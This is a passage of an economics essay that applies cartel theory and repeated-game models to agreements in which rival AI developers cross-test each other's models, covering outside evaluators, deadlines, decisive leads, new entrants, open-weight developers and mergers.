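Some price-fixing cartels have hired accountants to audit their members' sales. An outside evaluator embedded in both laboratories, of the kind developers began to promise in 2026, could do something similar for a testing agreement. Under a duty of confidentiality, it could examine material that neither firm would want to show its rival. It could compare the model supplied for testing with the one in use, and read the tester's working notes as well as its final report.

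A modest improvement in the evidence can be enough to deter breaches. In the running example, with δ = 0.75 and false alarms in 5 per cent of rounds, the partner must detect at least 43 per cent of breaches for the threat of permanent withdrawal to deter them. If it detects only 40 per cent, an evaluator could make the threat effective by raising the detection rate to 45 per cent, or by reducing false alarms to 3 per cent, which would lower the required detection rate to about 39 per cent.

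An investigator who can tell an accident from a deliberate breach may help more than one who only counts failures. In a follow-up experiment, Rand, Fudenberg and Anna Dreber kept the random errors but let subjects see what their partners had intended. Subjects then cooperated about as much as in games without errors. An investigator would have to infer intentions from emails, logs and interviews, so it could not be as reliable as the computer in the experiment.

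The evaluator can also prevent confusion about who breached first by giving both firms the same verdict at the same time. If firm A privately concludes that firm B cheated and stops testing, B may see only that A has stopped and treat that as the first breach. In Green and Porter's model, the market price is the shared signal, because every firm sees it and knows when the punishment begins and ends.

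Evidence does not sustain cooperation by itself, though. One argument about AI evaluation in general is that it helps mainly when combined with other tools, such as commitments, repeated dealings, reputation and penalties. The firms must bind themselves to allow the evaluation, have it done properly and act on the result. The evaluator's report would not deter a breach if the firms would carry on as before whatever it found.

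By the same argument, an evaluator should be judged by how much it reduces the cost of reaching a good outcome. If it halved the rate of false alarms from 5 to 2.5 per cent, at δ = 0.9, cooperation under permanent withdrawal would be worth about 33 to each firm instead of 28. If both firms stay honest, each could then pay up to about 0.6 a round for the evaluator without being worse off. A higher price might still be reasonable if the evaluator also caught more breaches, or if the public gained from better tests and someone else paid part of the bill.

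An evaluator would still make some errors. It can examine only what a firm shows it, and a firm that wants to hide a finding may keep it out of the written record. The evaluator may also use the same methods as the testers and so overlook the same flaws. If the two firms pay its fees, it may be slow to accuse either of them, which reduces false alarms but leaves more real breaches unreported. The firms could pay it through a common fund and fix its term in advance, so neither could dismiss it for an unwelcome verdict.

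## Deadlines, decisive leads and rising stakes

Rivals cannot punish a firm that has nothing left to lose in later rounds, even if they detect its breach immediately. The threshold calculation assumed that every round offers the same payoffs and the same chance of another round. Rival AI developers cannot rely on either assumption, because their agreement may have an end date, one of them may pull far ahead, and each new model may be worth more than the last.

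### A known last round

If the firms know which round is the last, both will breach in it. The threat of withdrawal then has no force in the round before, because each firm already expects the other to breach in the last round whatever it does. Both therefore breach in that round too, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

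In the running example, an agreement for exactly four rounds of tests would leave each firm with a total of 8, though each could have had 24. A hundred-round agreement would unravel in the same way. People do not follow this logic all the way. Students in Dal Bó's fixed-length games, for example, cooperated in the early rounds. Company lawyers, however, might follow it completely.

When the end is uncertain, the argument has no last round to start from. If every round has a 75 per cent chance of leading to another, a firm in round forty expects three more rounds on average, just as it did in round one, so it has as much to lose by breaching. But this holds only if the number of rounds has no known upper limit. If both firms know that the arrangement cannot outlast round forty, they will breach in that round if they reach it, and cooperation unravels backwards from there.

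A lasting drop in δ has the same effect, even if it is several rounds away. Suppose a new law will probably replace the agreement in ten rounds, and δ will then fall from 0.9 to 0.2, too low even for taking turns. Cooperation unravels from that date back to the present.

A fixed term does less harm if the firms can renew it. Suppose they sign up for four rounds at a time and ignore interest. A firm that breaches the agreement in the last round of a term gains 4 but loses the chance of further terms, each worth 16 more than no cooperation. A 20 per cent chance of renewal at the end of every term is enough to deter the breach. A notice period is riskier because once one firm gives notice, both know which round is the last.

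### A lead that punishment cannot touch

In a race, a single breach might be enough to win. A developer that skimps on its rival's tests can move those engineers to its own next model, release it first and take the best customers. Let w be the chance that a breach wins such a lead, and L the winner's payoff in every later round. If the attempt fails, the partner withdraws and the breaching firm gets P. The threat deters breach if

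R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[wL + (1 − w)P]/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/[T − P − w(L − P)].

If the winner earns 10 a round, the threshold is 0.5/(1 − w). If a firm earns nothing once its rival wins the lead, the stricter threshold, which applies when a firm thinks its partner is only 50% likely to cooperate, becomes 0.6/(1 − w).

| Chance that a breach wins the lead (w) | Threshold | Stricter threshold |
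|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 | Out of reach |
| 0.50 | Out of reach | Out of reach |

With a larger prize, the threat of punishment fails at a lower w. If the winner earns 20 a round, no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation once w reaches about 0.22.

This is the strongest objection to relying on withdrawal in a race. A harsher punishment would not help if it could not affect the winner, and better monitoring would help only if it exposed the breach before the lead was secure.

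The formula may understate the problem because it assumes that the lead ends when the arrangement does. A merger or the loss of key staff could end the tests but leave the lead intact, and the firm should then discount the lead only for interest. With the earlier illustrative values of 0.76 for the continuation probability and 2 per cent for interest, future cooperation is worth 11.7 to a firm. A breach gains it 4 immediately, so losing that cooperation would outweigh the gain by 7.7. A permanent lead worth an extra 8 a round has a present value of 400, so a 2 per cent chance of winning it is worth 8, which is enough to justify a breach.

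### How long leads last

One reply is that leads erode as rivals catch up and customers switch firms, so the former leader needs partners again. The table shows the last calculation repeated for leads of different average lengths.

| Average length of the lead | Chance of winning it above which breach pays |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 2% |
| Ten rounds | 12% |
| Four rounds | 26% |
| Two rounds | 50% |
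| One round | 98% |

Some leads in AI have been short. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model with comparable published scores. GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for longer, but by March 2024 Anthropic was reporting better results on many standard tests. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), cites DeepSeek as an example of how quickly a newcomer can acquire significant capabilities.

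If a round runs from one major release to the next, these leads lasted perhaps one to three rounds. A breach would then be worthwhile only if the developer had a good chance of winning. This makes the reply fairly persuasive for ordinary commercial leads, but two cases are little evidence, and we cannot tell from release dates how far ahead a laboratory is internally. Future leads could also grow instead of shrinking if a model greatly speeds up research on its successor, and the length of earlier leads would then be a poor guide.

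The risk of accidents also weakens the incentive to race, since a developer that wins by skipping tests may release a dangerous product. If that risk reduces the winner's expected payoff from 10 to 7 a round, the threshold at w = 0.5 falls from 1 to 0.73. This deters only developers that take the risk seriously and expect to bear the losses. If an accident at any company would hurt the whole industry, holding back gives a developer less protection when it expects its rival to race anyway.

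### Temporary booms and steady growth

An unusually valuable round may also tempt a firm to cheat. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, found that firms colluding on price are often more tempted to cheat when demand is high. The full argument appears in an earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984).

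In the simplest case, several firms have the same constant unit cost and observe demand before setting prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market, so it gains more from cheating when demand is high. The firms punish cheating by pricing at cost forever. Because demand varies independently from one period to the next, the loss from this punishment depends on average future demand, not current demand. Above a certain level of demand, the gain from undercutting the monopoly price exceeds that loss. The firms then collude at a lower price, just low enough to remove the temptation to cheat.

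In the running example with δ = 0.75, future cooperation is worth 12. If an important release more than triples that round's payoffs, the gain from breach rises above 12 and the threat of punishment no longer deters it. The developers might preserve the arrangement by exchanging less in that round, for example limiting the tests to a narrow class of dangers.

The result depends on the boom being temporary. If payoffs are multiplied by g each round, δg replaces δ in the threshold condition. With δ = 0.45, growth of 20 per cent a round raises this product to 0.54, so cooperation becomes possible. With δ = 0.75, payoffs that shrink by 40 per cent a round lower it to 0.45, and cooperation fails. A developer therefore has more reason to keep its word if it expects its next model to matter more than the current one, and less reason if it thinks the current model is the decisive one.

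Rotemberg and Saloner support their theory with evidence from three industries. Timothy Bresnahan had found that competition best explained American car prices in the boom year of 1955, while collusion better explained those of 1954 and 1956. In the railway cartel discussed earlier, the worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years with the largest rail shipments. Low rates could have attracted some of that traffic, but ice also closed the competing lake route for longer in those years, for 58 to 69 days compared with 35 to 58 in the others. Cement prices tended to fall relative to other prices when the economy grew faster.

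Broader evidence is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, but did find that prices moved more strongly against the business cycle in industries with high profit margins, as the theory predicts.

### Sharing findings as a product nears the market

The value of cooperation can change during a single project. In *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D*, Erkal and Minehart (2014) asked when rivals in a research race will license their findings to each other. Their basic result is that firms become less likely to share as they get closer to bringing a product to market.

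In the model, each firm must complete two research steps before it can sell anything. A firm that is ahead can license a completed step to its rival for a fee. Since the fee can divide any joint gain, the firms share whenever sharing raises their combined profit. In an illustrative example, a firm earns 10 per unit of time while it is alone in the market, each firm earns 4 once both are in the market, and research costs 1.

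If one firm has finished and the other lacks only the second step, the leader earns 10 while its rival spends 1, for a joint income of 9. Sharing would bring the rival into the market immediately and reduce their joint income to 8, so the firms do not share.

Earlier, when the leader has completed one step and its rival none, the rival may still finish first. Sharing at this point makes the first sales come sooner. A formula in the 2008 working-paper version, *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development*, weighs this benefit against the loss of monopoly profits if the leader finishes first. In the example, the benefit is 11, with a weight of at least a quarter, and the loss is 1, with the remaining weight. The weighted benefit exceeds the weighted loss by at least 2, so the firms share.

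The pattern can reverse when competition would leave both firms with low profits. A firm that falls behind may then quit, so the leader withholds its first finding, hoping to have the market to itself. If the rival stays in the race, the firms may still share the second step. Differences in research ability can also reverse the pattern.

Erkal and Minehart cite General Motors and Toyota, which ended more than six years of joint work on fuel cells in 2006 because they could no longer agree on terms for sharing intellectual property. One case cannot confirm the theory, but Erkal and Minehart also cite a study by Lerner and Merges, who found that most biotechnology alliances began at the earliest stages of research.

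This model does not test the threat of withdrawal, because courts enforce the licences in it. It suggests that R may fall as a product nears the market. If R falls from 6 to 4 in the running example, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Findings about dangers may follow a different pattern from findings about how to build a product. A report that an AI model gives dangerous advice helps a rival copy it less than a finding about how to build it would, and may be most useful just before release.

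### An AI race in the laboratory

Developers may also change their behaviour when they fall behind, and some have made safety commitments that lapse when a rival leads. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online to play as competing technology companies. Each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half. The table shows a player's payoff in each round.

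| The player's choice | Competitor acts safely | Competitor acts unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race ended at random after at least five rounds and lasted nine on average (the instructions mistakenly said ten). The player with the most steps then won 100, or both got 50 if they tied. A winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race, but a loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

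The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at each of the higher levels. The researchers had predicted that people would act more safely at 90 than at 60 per cent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after participants had behaved differently from what the original model predicted.

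The paper's title claims more about falling behind than the data can support, because the finding comes from exploratory analysis and depends on the model used. In one version, when both players had just acted safely, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In a version that left out the participant's first-round choice, the effect was weaker and no longer significant (p = 0.113). After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were more inclined to act unsafely again.

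The competitor's last move was a more reliable predictor. When both sides had been acting safely, an unsafe move by the competitor was associated with nearly double the odds of an unsafe reply. This is consistent with retaliation, but the researchers caution that such associations do not establish cause and effect.

The experiment does not directly test permanent withdrawal. In a single round, both players do better if both act unsafely than if both act safely, so a return to mutual unsafe play is a punishment only if the setback risk is high enough. Over a whole race, two players who always act safely have an expected payoff of 59 each. For two who always act unsafely, it is 68 each before the setback risk is counted, about 61 if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, and 27 if it is 60 per cent. The group with the lowest risk therefore faced no real dilemma.

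The rules allow a small decisive lead, since a single unsafe move against someone who always acts safely is enough to finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that move carries only about a 7 per cent risk of a setback. The researchers therefore found that always acting safely was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium among the four strategies they considered was to start safely and then copy the competitor's last move.

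### A theorem about AGI development

Young claims to have found conditions under which AGI developers would keep cooperating. Each developer decides whether to cooperate, how much computing power to commit and whether to share information. Shared information adds to a common pool of knowledge, and auditors check some developers in each round. The theorem promises a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which everyone always cooperates and shares, provided that three conditions hold:

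1. The benefits of shared knowledge are large enough: β > γ + ξ/μ.
2. Verification is affordable: θ ≤ μβ/δ.
3. Punishment is credible: ξ ≥ λα/δ.

In the accompanying proof sketch, a developer gets μβ from cooperation (R), λα from defection (T) and ξ under punishment (P). The other two symbols are γ, the boost that sharing gives to a developer's own progress, and θ, the loss from failing verification.

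As written, the theorem proves cooperation only where no firm has a reason to breach, because its conditions are much stronger than they look. Since δ is below 1, the third condition makes ξ larger than λα. If γ is not negative, the first makes μβ larger than ξ. Together they make R larger than T, so a developer would earn more by cooperating even in a single round. They also make P larger than T, although punishment is supposed to leave a firm worse off. Young describes ξ as a security loss, so the proof may be missing a minus sign.

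The proof also relies on a result for perfect monitoring, although Young assumes that an audit catches only 80 per cent of defections. In the running example, an 80 per cent detection rate would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.56, or to 0.71 if auditors checked each firm in only half the rounds. The model's payoff equations leave out the choice between cooperating and defecting, so the proof has to supply those payoffs separately. The discount factor is constant, and no developer can win a lead that puts it beyond punishment. Young calls the framework a first sketch and acknowledges that real developers may put short-term gains ahead of survival.

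The proposed mechanisms are more useful than the theorem. Members of a consortium would pool their models and lose access within 72 hours of a verified violation. If the pool becomes more valuable as members add to it, an expelled member loses more. In the running example, if a breach has a 25 per cent chance of winning a permanent lead, raising R from 6 to 8 lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.33. This assumes that a breaching firm cannot take the pooled work with it.

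## New entrants

A pool of safety findings becomes more useful as more firms contribute to it, whereas a price cartel has to divide the same profit among more members. A newcomer that joins and follows the rules can therefore make sharing safety findings easier to sustain and price fixing harder.

### The threshold for n firms

Suppose n identical firms keep their price high and share a profit of Π equally, so that each gets Π/n a round. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole of Π once, after which a price war removes all profit. The threat of this war deters it if

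(Π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π,

which gives δ* = 1 − 1/n. As Levenstein and Suslow explain in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), another member reduces every firm's share of the collusive profit without reducing what a cheat can take.

Now suppose that each of n developers can spend c a round to produce a safety finding, such as a better test for dangerous advice. The finding is worth b to every member, including the firm that produced it. Since b is less than c, no firm would produce one for its own use. If all contribute, each gets nb − c. A firm that stops contributing while the others continue gets (n − 1)b, and if nobody contributes, each gets 0. With these values for R, T and P, the usual formula gives

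δ* = (c − b)/((n − 1)b).

A firm gains c − b by breaching, however many members the pool has, but each new member adds b to what the firm loses when the pool collapses. The table uses illustrative values of b = 1 and c = 1.5.

| Number of firms | Threshold for price collusion | Threshold for shared findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
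| 10 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

If every firm has a discount factor of 0.7, two or three of them can collude on price, but a fourth member would break the cartel. The same four firms could easily keep pooling their findings. A merger that removes a member has the opposite effects of entry.

The thresholds for shared findings are calculated on the assumption that every finding is new. If firms often discover the same flaws, so that each extra finding adds, say, 20 per cent less value than the one before, the threshold is 0.70 for two firms, 0.48 for three and 0.40 for four. New members still lower the threshold, but a pair of firms needs much more patience than if every finding were new.

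If cross-testing requires every developer to test every other developer's model, a new member adds both a tester and a model to test. The gain from breach and the later loss grow in proportion, so the threshold in the running example stays at 0.5. The workload grows faster than the membership, from two tests a round in total with two developers to twenty with five.

### When one member breaches

These thresholds assume that every member withdraws permanently after a single breach. This makes honest cooperation fragile in a large group. If each member has a 2.5 per cent chance of being falsely accused in each round, an honest group of two lasts about 20 rounds on average, and a group of ten lasts four or five.

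The rule also requires each firm to trust all the others. Suppose a firm thinks that each of the others is equally likely to follow permanent withdrawal or constant breach, independently of the rest. One constant breacher is enough to end cooperation after the first round, so contributing costs the firm c − b at once and brings later benefits only if all the others cooperate, which has a probability of (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. With b = 1 and c = 1.5, the stricter threshold falls from 0.67 for two firms to 0.57 for three, because a bigger pool offers a larger reward. It then rises to 0.62 for four, 0.70 for five and 0.97 for ten, because a bigger pool is also more likely to include a constant breacher.

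Expelling the firm that breaches is less destructive than general withdrawal. In a group of three, expulsion leaves the other two firms with 0.5 each per round, while general withdrawal leaves them with nothing. The threat is equally strong if the two can keep their findings from the expelled firm, because the breacher then gets 0 under either response. The two remaining firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep cooperating.

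If the findings are public, expelling the breacher doesn't punish it, because it still collects 2 a round from the other two firms, more than the 1.5 it got as a contributor. It would be deterred only if the other two stopped contributing as well, but they would rather continue without it. This is the kind of partial renegotiation that worried Farrell and Maskin.

Real cartels seldom rely on collective retaliation. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had successfully prosecuted since 1990. Members retaliated against cheating in only 19 per cent of them. A third had agreed in advance on compensation, usually requiring a firm that had sold more than its quota to buy from those that had sold less.

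The two economists then estimated what made a cartel more likely to end for reasons other than an outside investigation. In any given year, this risk was about four times as high for cartels that retaliated and about one seventh as high for those with compensation rules. Retaliation may be a symptom as well as a cause of a cartel's failure, but the result suggests that a large group should agree on how to remedy lapses before it needs to punish them.

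More members also make it more likely that one is too impatient to cooperate. If each firm independently has a 90 per cent chance of being patient enough, the chance that they all are is 81 per cent for two firms, 59 per cent for five and 35 per cent for ten. Levenstein and Suslow found that the risk of collapse was more than three times as high when a cartel had a member whose income did not cover its interest payments. General market interest rates had no clear effect.

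### Firms that stay outside

An entrant may prefer not to join a cooperating group. Economists call a group stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A research pool that publishes all its findings is unstable, because a firm that leaves while the others continue saves its costs and still gets their findings. If members share findings only with each other, every firm has a reason to join.

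Most arrangements would probably fall between these extremes. Let s be the share of each finding's value that reaches outsiders. If a group of three expels a breacher and the other two continue, the breacher still gets 2s a round, and the threshold discount factor becomes 0.25/(1 − s). The threshold is 0.5 if half the value reaches outsiders, and no discount factor is high enough if three quarters does. Publishing a safety finding protects more people, but it weakens the incentive to produce the next one. Members could limit this problem by sharing findings among themselves at once and publishing them a few months later, except when a danger is urgent.

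An outsider can also take customers from members whose tests delay a release. Suppose a firm loses 1 per round to the outsider if it tests properly, but nothing if it skips the tests and releases early. In the running example, R then falls from 6 to 5 and the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.63. A loss of 2 would raise it to 0.75. If the outsider takes the same amount from every developer whether or not it tests, the threshold does not change. Outside competition therefore weakens the agreement only when firms that keep the agreement lose more to the outsider than firms that break it.

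A growing outsider might eventually end the arrangement. The earlier illustrative risks from mergers and staffing put δ at about 0.75. An independent 15 per cent chance each round that entry ends the agreement lowers δ to 0.63. That is still high enough for the firm with a threshold of 0.5 to keep cooperating, but not for the firm with better in-house testers, whose threshold is 0.67.

An outsider can make a price cartel harder to sustain. If the outsider holds a fifth of the market and two colluding firms split the rest, each has 40 per cent. A member that can take the whole market by undercutting then needs a discount factor of at least 0.6 to keep cooperating, compared with 0.5 without the outsider. Being an outsider may also become more attractive as the number of competitors grows. In a 1973 model that Levenstein and Suslow cite, Reinhard Selten put the dividing line between few and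 many firms at five. Levenstein and Suslow looked for such a line in their data and found no significant effect.

Levenstein and Suslow also cite a 1989 paper by Joseph Harrington, which shows that firms able to respond to entry with predatory behaviour may sustain collusion without any other barrier to entry. In their sample, 36 per cent of cartels tried to exclude competitors, for example by refusing to license technology or by starting targeted price wars. They write that these cartels were somewhat less likely to break up, but their estimates suggest roughly double the risk. Most of these estimates are not statistically clear, and the higher risk may arise because cartels facing a serious threat are the most likely to attack outsiders.

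Exclusion can also backfire. Members of a European cartel in insulated pipes tried for years to stop a competitor called Powerpipe from expanding, and allegedly lured away its managers. Powerpipe's complaint to the European Commission triggered the investigation into the cartel.

### Sharing technology to keep a rival out

A leader could fight a potential entrant or give it something in return for staying out. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), examines the second option in a technology race between two states. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in exchange the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The paper's precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

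Paying the laggard in cash may not work. Once the laggard can no longer catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard could take the money and continue to race. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume the race if the sharing stops, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

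Whether the leader and a laggard can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them. If modest advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out, provided the laggard is far enough behind. If modest advances are more valuable and the prize for winning the race is also high, the two can avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to force the leader to make a deal. In some cases, the gap must be neither too large nor too small.

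The idea partly addresses the problem of decisive leads, because sharing keeps the gap from growing too large for punishment to work. However, it suits a race between two states better than an industry with many possible entrants. A company that paid one laggard to stay out might attract others hoping for the same deal. A company's promise not to build a competing product could also amount to dividing the market, which would harm customers and risk legal trouble.

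### Why cartels end

Most theoretical models of collusion leave out entry, although Levenstein and Suslow regard it as one of the biggest challenges a cartel faces. Their 2006 survey includes case studies of 19 industries with 50 periods of collusion. Entry was the main cause of disruption in just over a third of these periods. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter, and cheating ended only three.

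Larger samples give a different ranking. In the four that the survey compares, cheating and disagreement ended between 24 and 59 per cent of cartels, while entry and substitute products ended between 16 and 41 per cent and were never the more common cause. Much of the difference arises because these samples group cheating with disagreement. If we combine cheating with bargaining problems in the case studies too, they account for about a third of the endings, roughly as many as entry. The evidence therefore shows that entry is a major threat, but not that it matters more than conflict among members.

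Levenstein and Suslow observe that bargaining problems sometimes decline as cartel members learn to work together, while entry becomes more likely as outsiders have time to respond to high prices. American salt producers repeatedly tried to collude in the nineteenth century, but each attempt collapsed within a year or two because others could enter too easily. British shipping cartels had more success against entrants. A typical price war cut rates by half on the entrant's routes and lasted about three months, although the cartels sometimes admitted newcomers peacefully.

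Antitrust enforcement ended most of the 81 more recent cartels. Outside investigations ended 49, and another 17 ended when a member applied for leniency. Growth in production by firms outside the cartel ended seven, and cheating ended six. In the vitamin B6 market, Chinese producers increased their share of world output from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993. By the first half of 1994, the cartel's members had decided their agreement was no longer viable.

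When a cartel ends because a member confesses, the underlying cause may also be an outsider. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to cartels in methionine and methylglucamine. It reported the methionine cartel, which no longer had much effect on prices and which Monsanto, a large outside producer, had refused to join. It did not report the methylglucamine cartel, whose two members controlled the whole world market. Entry may therefore have ended more cartels than the seven counted.

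Levenstein and Suslow found no clear relationship between the number of members and the risk of collapse. The cartels they studied had 7.4 members on average and ranged from two to 35. In an older American sample, 64 per cent of cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52 per cent of smaller ones. These findings are compatible with the threshold formula, which concerns whether collusion is possible at all. A group too large to collude may never form a cartel for economists to study. The large cartels in these data often relied on a trade association, which probably helped them coordinate.

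In a thesis on cartel membership, Havell found that cartels with more firms joining and leaving had a lower risk of breakdown in each period. Small firms in large cartels were the most likely to join and leave. Their departures may matter too little to threaten the rest of the cartel.

### Group size and growth in the laboratory

Experiments avoid this selection problem because the researchers decide how many firms each market has. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) had subjects choose how much to produce in markets of two to five firms. They found some collusion with two firms, but three-firm markets tended to settle at the single-round equilibrium, and firms in markets of four or five never colluded.

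More time does not necessarily help larger groups of firms collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods and confirmed an earlier finding that pairs slowly become more collusive. None of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and their average output stayed above the single-round equilibrium.

The rise in the threshold alone does not seem to explain such a sharp drop. If firms choose output, have equal constant costs and face a straight-line demand curve, the threshold rises only from 0.53 for two firms to 0.61 for four. A likely reason is that each player has to guess what three others will do instead of one. Talking might make this easier. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several earlier studies that found less collusion in larger groups, but some of these results come from treatments in which subjects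 could not communicate.

All these experiments concern collusion in a market, where a new member reduces everyone's share. For a pool of safety findings, a minimum-effort game may be a better guide to the problem of trust. In this game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so each player wants to work hard only if all the others will. It resembles a stag hunt with many hunters. Weber reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that groups that start out large never coordinate efficiently in it.

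Weber found that groups that began small, where coordination is easier, could grow large and remain efficient if they added entrants who knew the group's history. An entrant that has seen others cooperate has reason to expect them to continue. But a developer can gain by skimping on its contribution, whereas a player in a minimum-effort game gains nothing by shirking while everyone else works. Slow growth may therefore establish trust among developers without removing their incentive to breach.

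This is a reason for developers to start with two or three members and admit others gradually. The founders could show each candidate a record of their past exchanges and how they handled disputes. In the example with b = 1 and c = 1.5, the stricter threshold rises once the group has more than three members, but only because a firm assumes each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of cooperating. A good record could justify much more confidence. If a firm in a group of five puts that chance at 90 per cent, the stricter threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.18.

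### Open-weight and newly founded AI developers

Some AI developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI and Anthropic both warned American policymakers in 2026 about the risks of powerful open-weight models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported in July. OpenAI has an open model of its own, so companies do not divide neatly into those that release open models and those that warn about them.

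Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because the developer cannot revoke access or update the safeguards after release. If a partner's cross-testing finds a flaw after release, the developer can fix its next model but not the copies people have already downloaded. Cross-testing is therefore most useful before release, when the developer has the most to lose by showing its model to a rival.

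Once an open-weight model is released, rivals and independent researchers can test it without permission. They can also check whether it matches the version supplied for an earlier test, which makes it easier to detect a developer that supplied a different one. But because the developer gets some outside testing even if it doesn't test anyone else's model, it loses less if a partner withdraws. Its threshold is therefore higher, as it is for the firm with better in-house testers.

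Members of a testing agreement are more tempted to breach it when an outsider is close behind and the tests take a long time. A developer with a four-month lead, like that of OpenAI's o1 over DeepSeek's R1, keeps most of it if tests delay a release by two weeks but loses all of it if they take four months. Faster testing may therefore protect an agreement better than a harsher penalty for skipping tests.

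Leading developers may also unintentionally help outsiders catch up. American officials allege that Chinese companies have used distillation, training a model on the outputs of another. Axios reports that, if the allegations are true, those companies built comparable systems at lower cost. A testing agreement that gives a newcomer generous access to members' models could create the same risk, so members might share findings with the newcomer before they share access.

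Newly founded developers may be more or less willing to cooperate than established ones. A start-up short of money may care little about the next round, but if it has few testers of its own, it may also gain more from the pool. If each finding is worth 1.25 to it instead of 1, its threshold in a group of three falls from 0.25 to 0.10, so even a fairly impatient start-up could have reason to cooperate.

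Members cannot observe a newcomer's discount factor, but they can ask it to contribute one finding before it receives any. In a group of three with b = 1 and c = 1.5, the newcomer loses 0.5 in the first round. It can then expect 1.5 in every later round if it cooperates, or 2 once if it breaches the agreement. Either plan is worth the initial loss only if the newcomer's discount factor is at least 0.25, which is also the threshold for keeping the agreement. The requirement therefore deters firms that would join only to take the others' findings and leave. It works only if members can recognise a worthless contribution, and a much larger initial loss would also keep out honest newcomers.

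## Mergers and acquisitions

A merger can affect cooperation in four ways, often at the same time. It leaves fewer firms and may make them less equal. It can also put a firm under an owner with different aims and end agreements that the firm signed before the sale.

### Fewer parties

A merger from three firms to two reverses the effects of entry. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain price collusion falls from 0.67 to 0.50. If each safety finding is worth 1 to every member and costs 1.5 to produce, the minimum for sharing findings rises from 0.25 to 0.50. The merger would therefore make price collusion sustainable for firms with a discount factor of 0.6, and firms with a discount factor of 0.4 could no longer sustain pooling their findings.

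This comparison treats the merged firm as if it had a single product. Suppose instead that it keeps both product lines and can use each finding in both. A finding is then worth 2 to the merged firm and costs 1.5, so the firm would produce findings even without a partner or a threat of punishment.

The remaining firm still gains 0.5 in a round by not contributing. If the merged firm keeps both research teams, the remaining firm loses 1.5 in every round after the merged firm stops sharing, so its threshold stays at 0.25. If the merged firm closes one team, the loss is only 0.5 a round and the threshold rises to 0.50. The merged firm has a reason to close a team if the two often discover the same flaws, because a second finding is worth its cost only if overlap with the first reduces its value by no more than a quarter.

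The merged firm will keep producing findings for its own benefit, so it must also be able to withhold them from a partner that breaches their agreement.

Cross-testing has the same threshold of 0.5 for any number of firms, but it needs at least two. If the only two members merge, their testers work for the same firm, and its management decides what to do about an embarrassing result.

### A firm too large to punish

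Ivaldi and colleagues found that the smaller of two firms is usually more tempted to undercut. In *Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, Compte, Jenny and Rey (2002) showed that the largest firm can be the obstacle to cooperation when each firm can supply only a limited amount. The largest firm has the most spare capacity to use if it undercuts, and its rivals may be too small to punish it by taking its customers afterwards.

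Suppose customers will buy 100 units at any price up to 1, and production costs nothing. Three firms can each make 40 units. If they collude at a price of 1 and share sales equally, each earns 33.3. A firm that slightly undercuts the others sells all 40 of its units and earns almost 40. In a price war it can still earn 20, since its rivals can supply only 80 units and it can sell the other 20 at the full price. The threshold discount factor is (40 − 33.3)/(40 − 20), or 0.33.

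Now two of the firms merge, and the new pair shares sales in proportion to capacity.

| Payoff | Each of three equal firms | Merged firm (80 units) | Remaining firm (40 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Undercutting | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Price war | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Threshold | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

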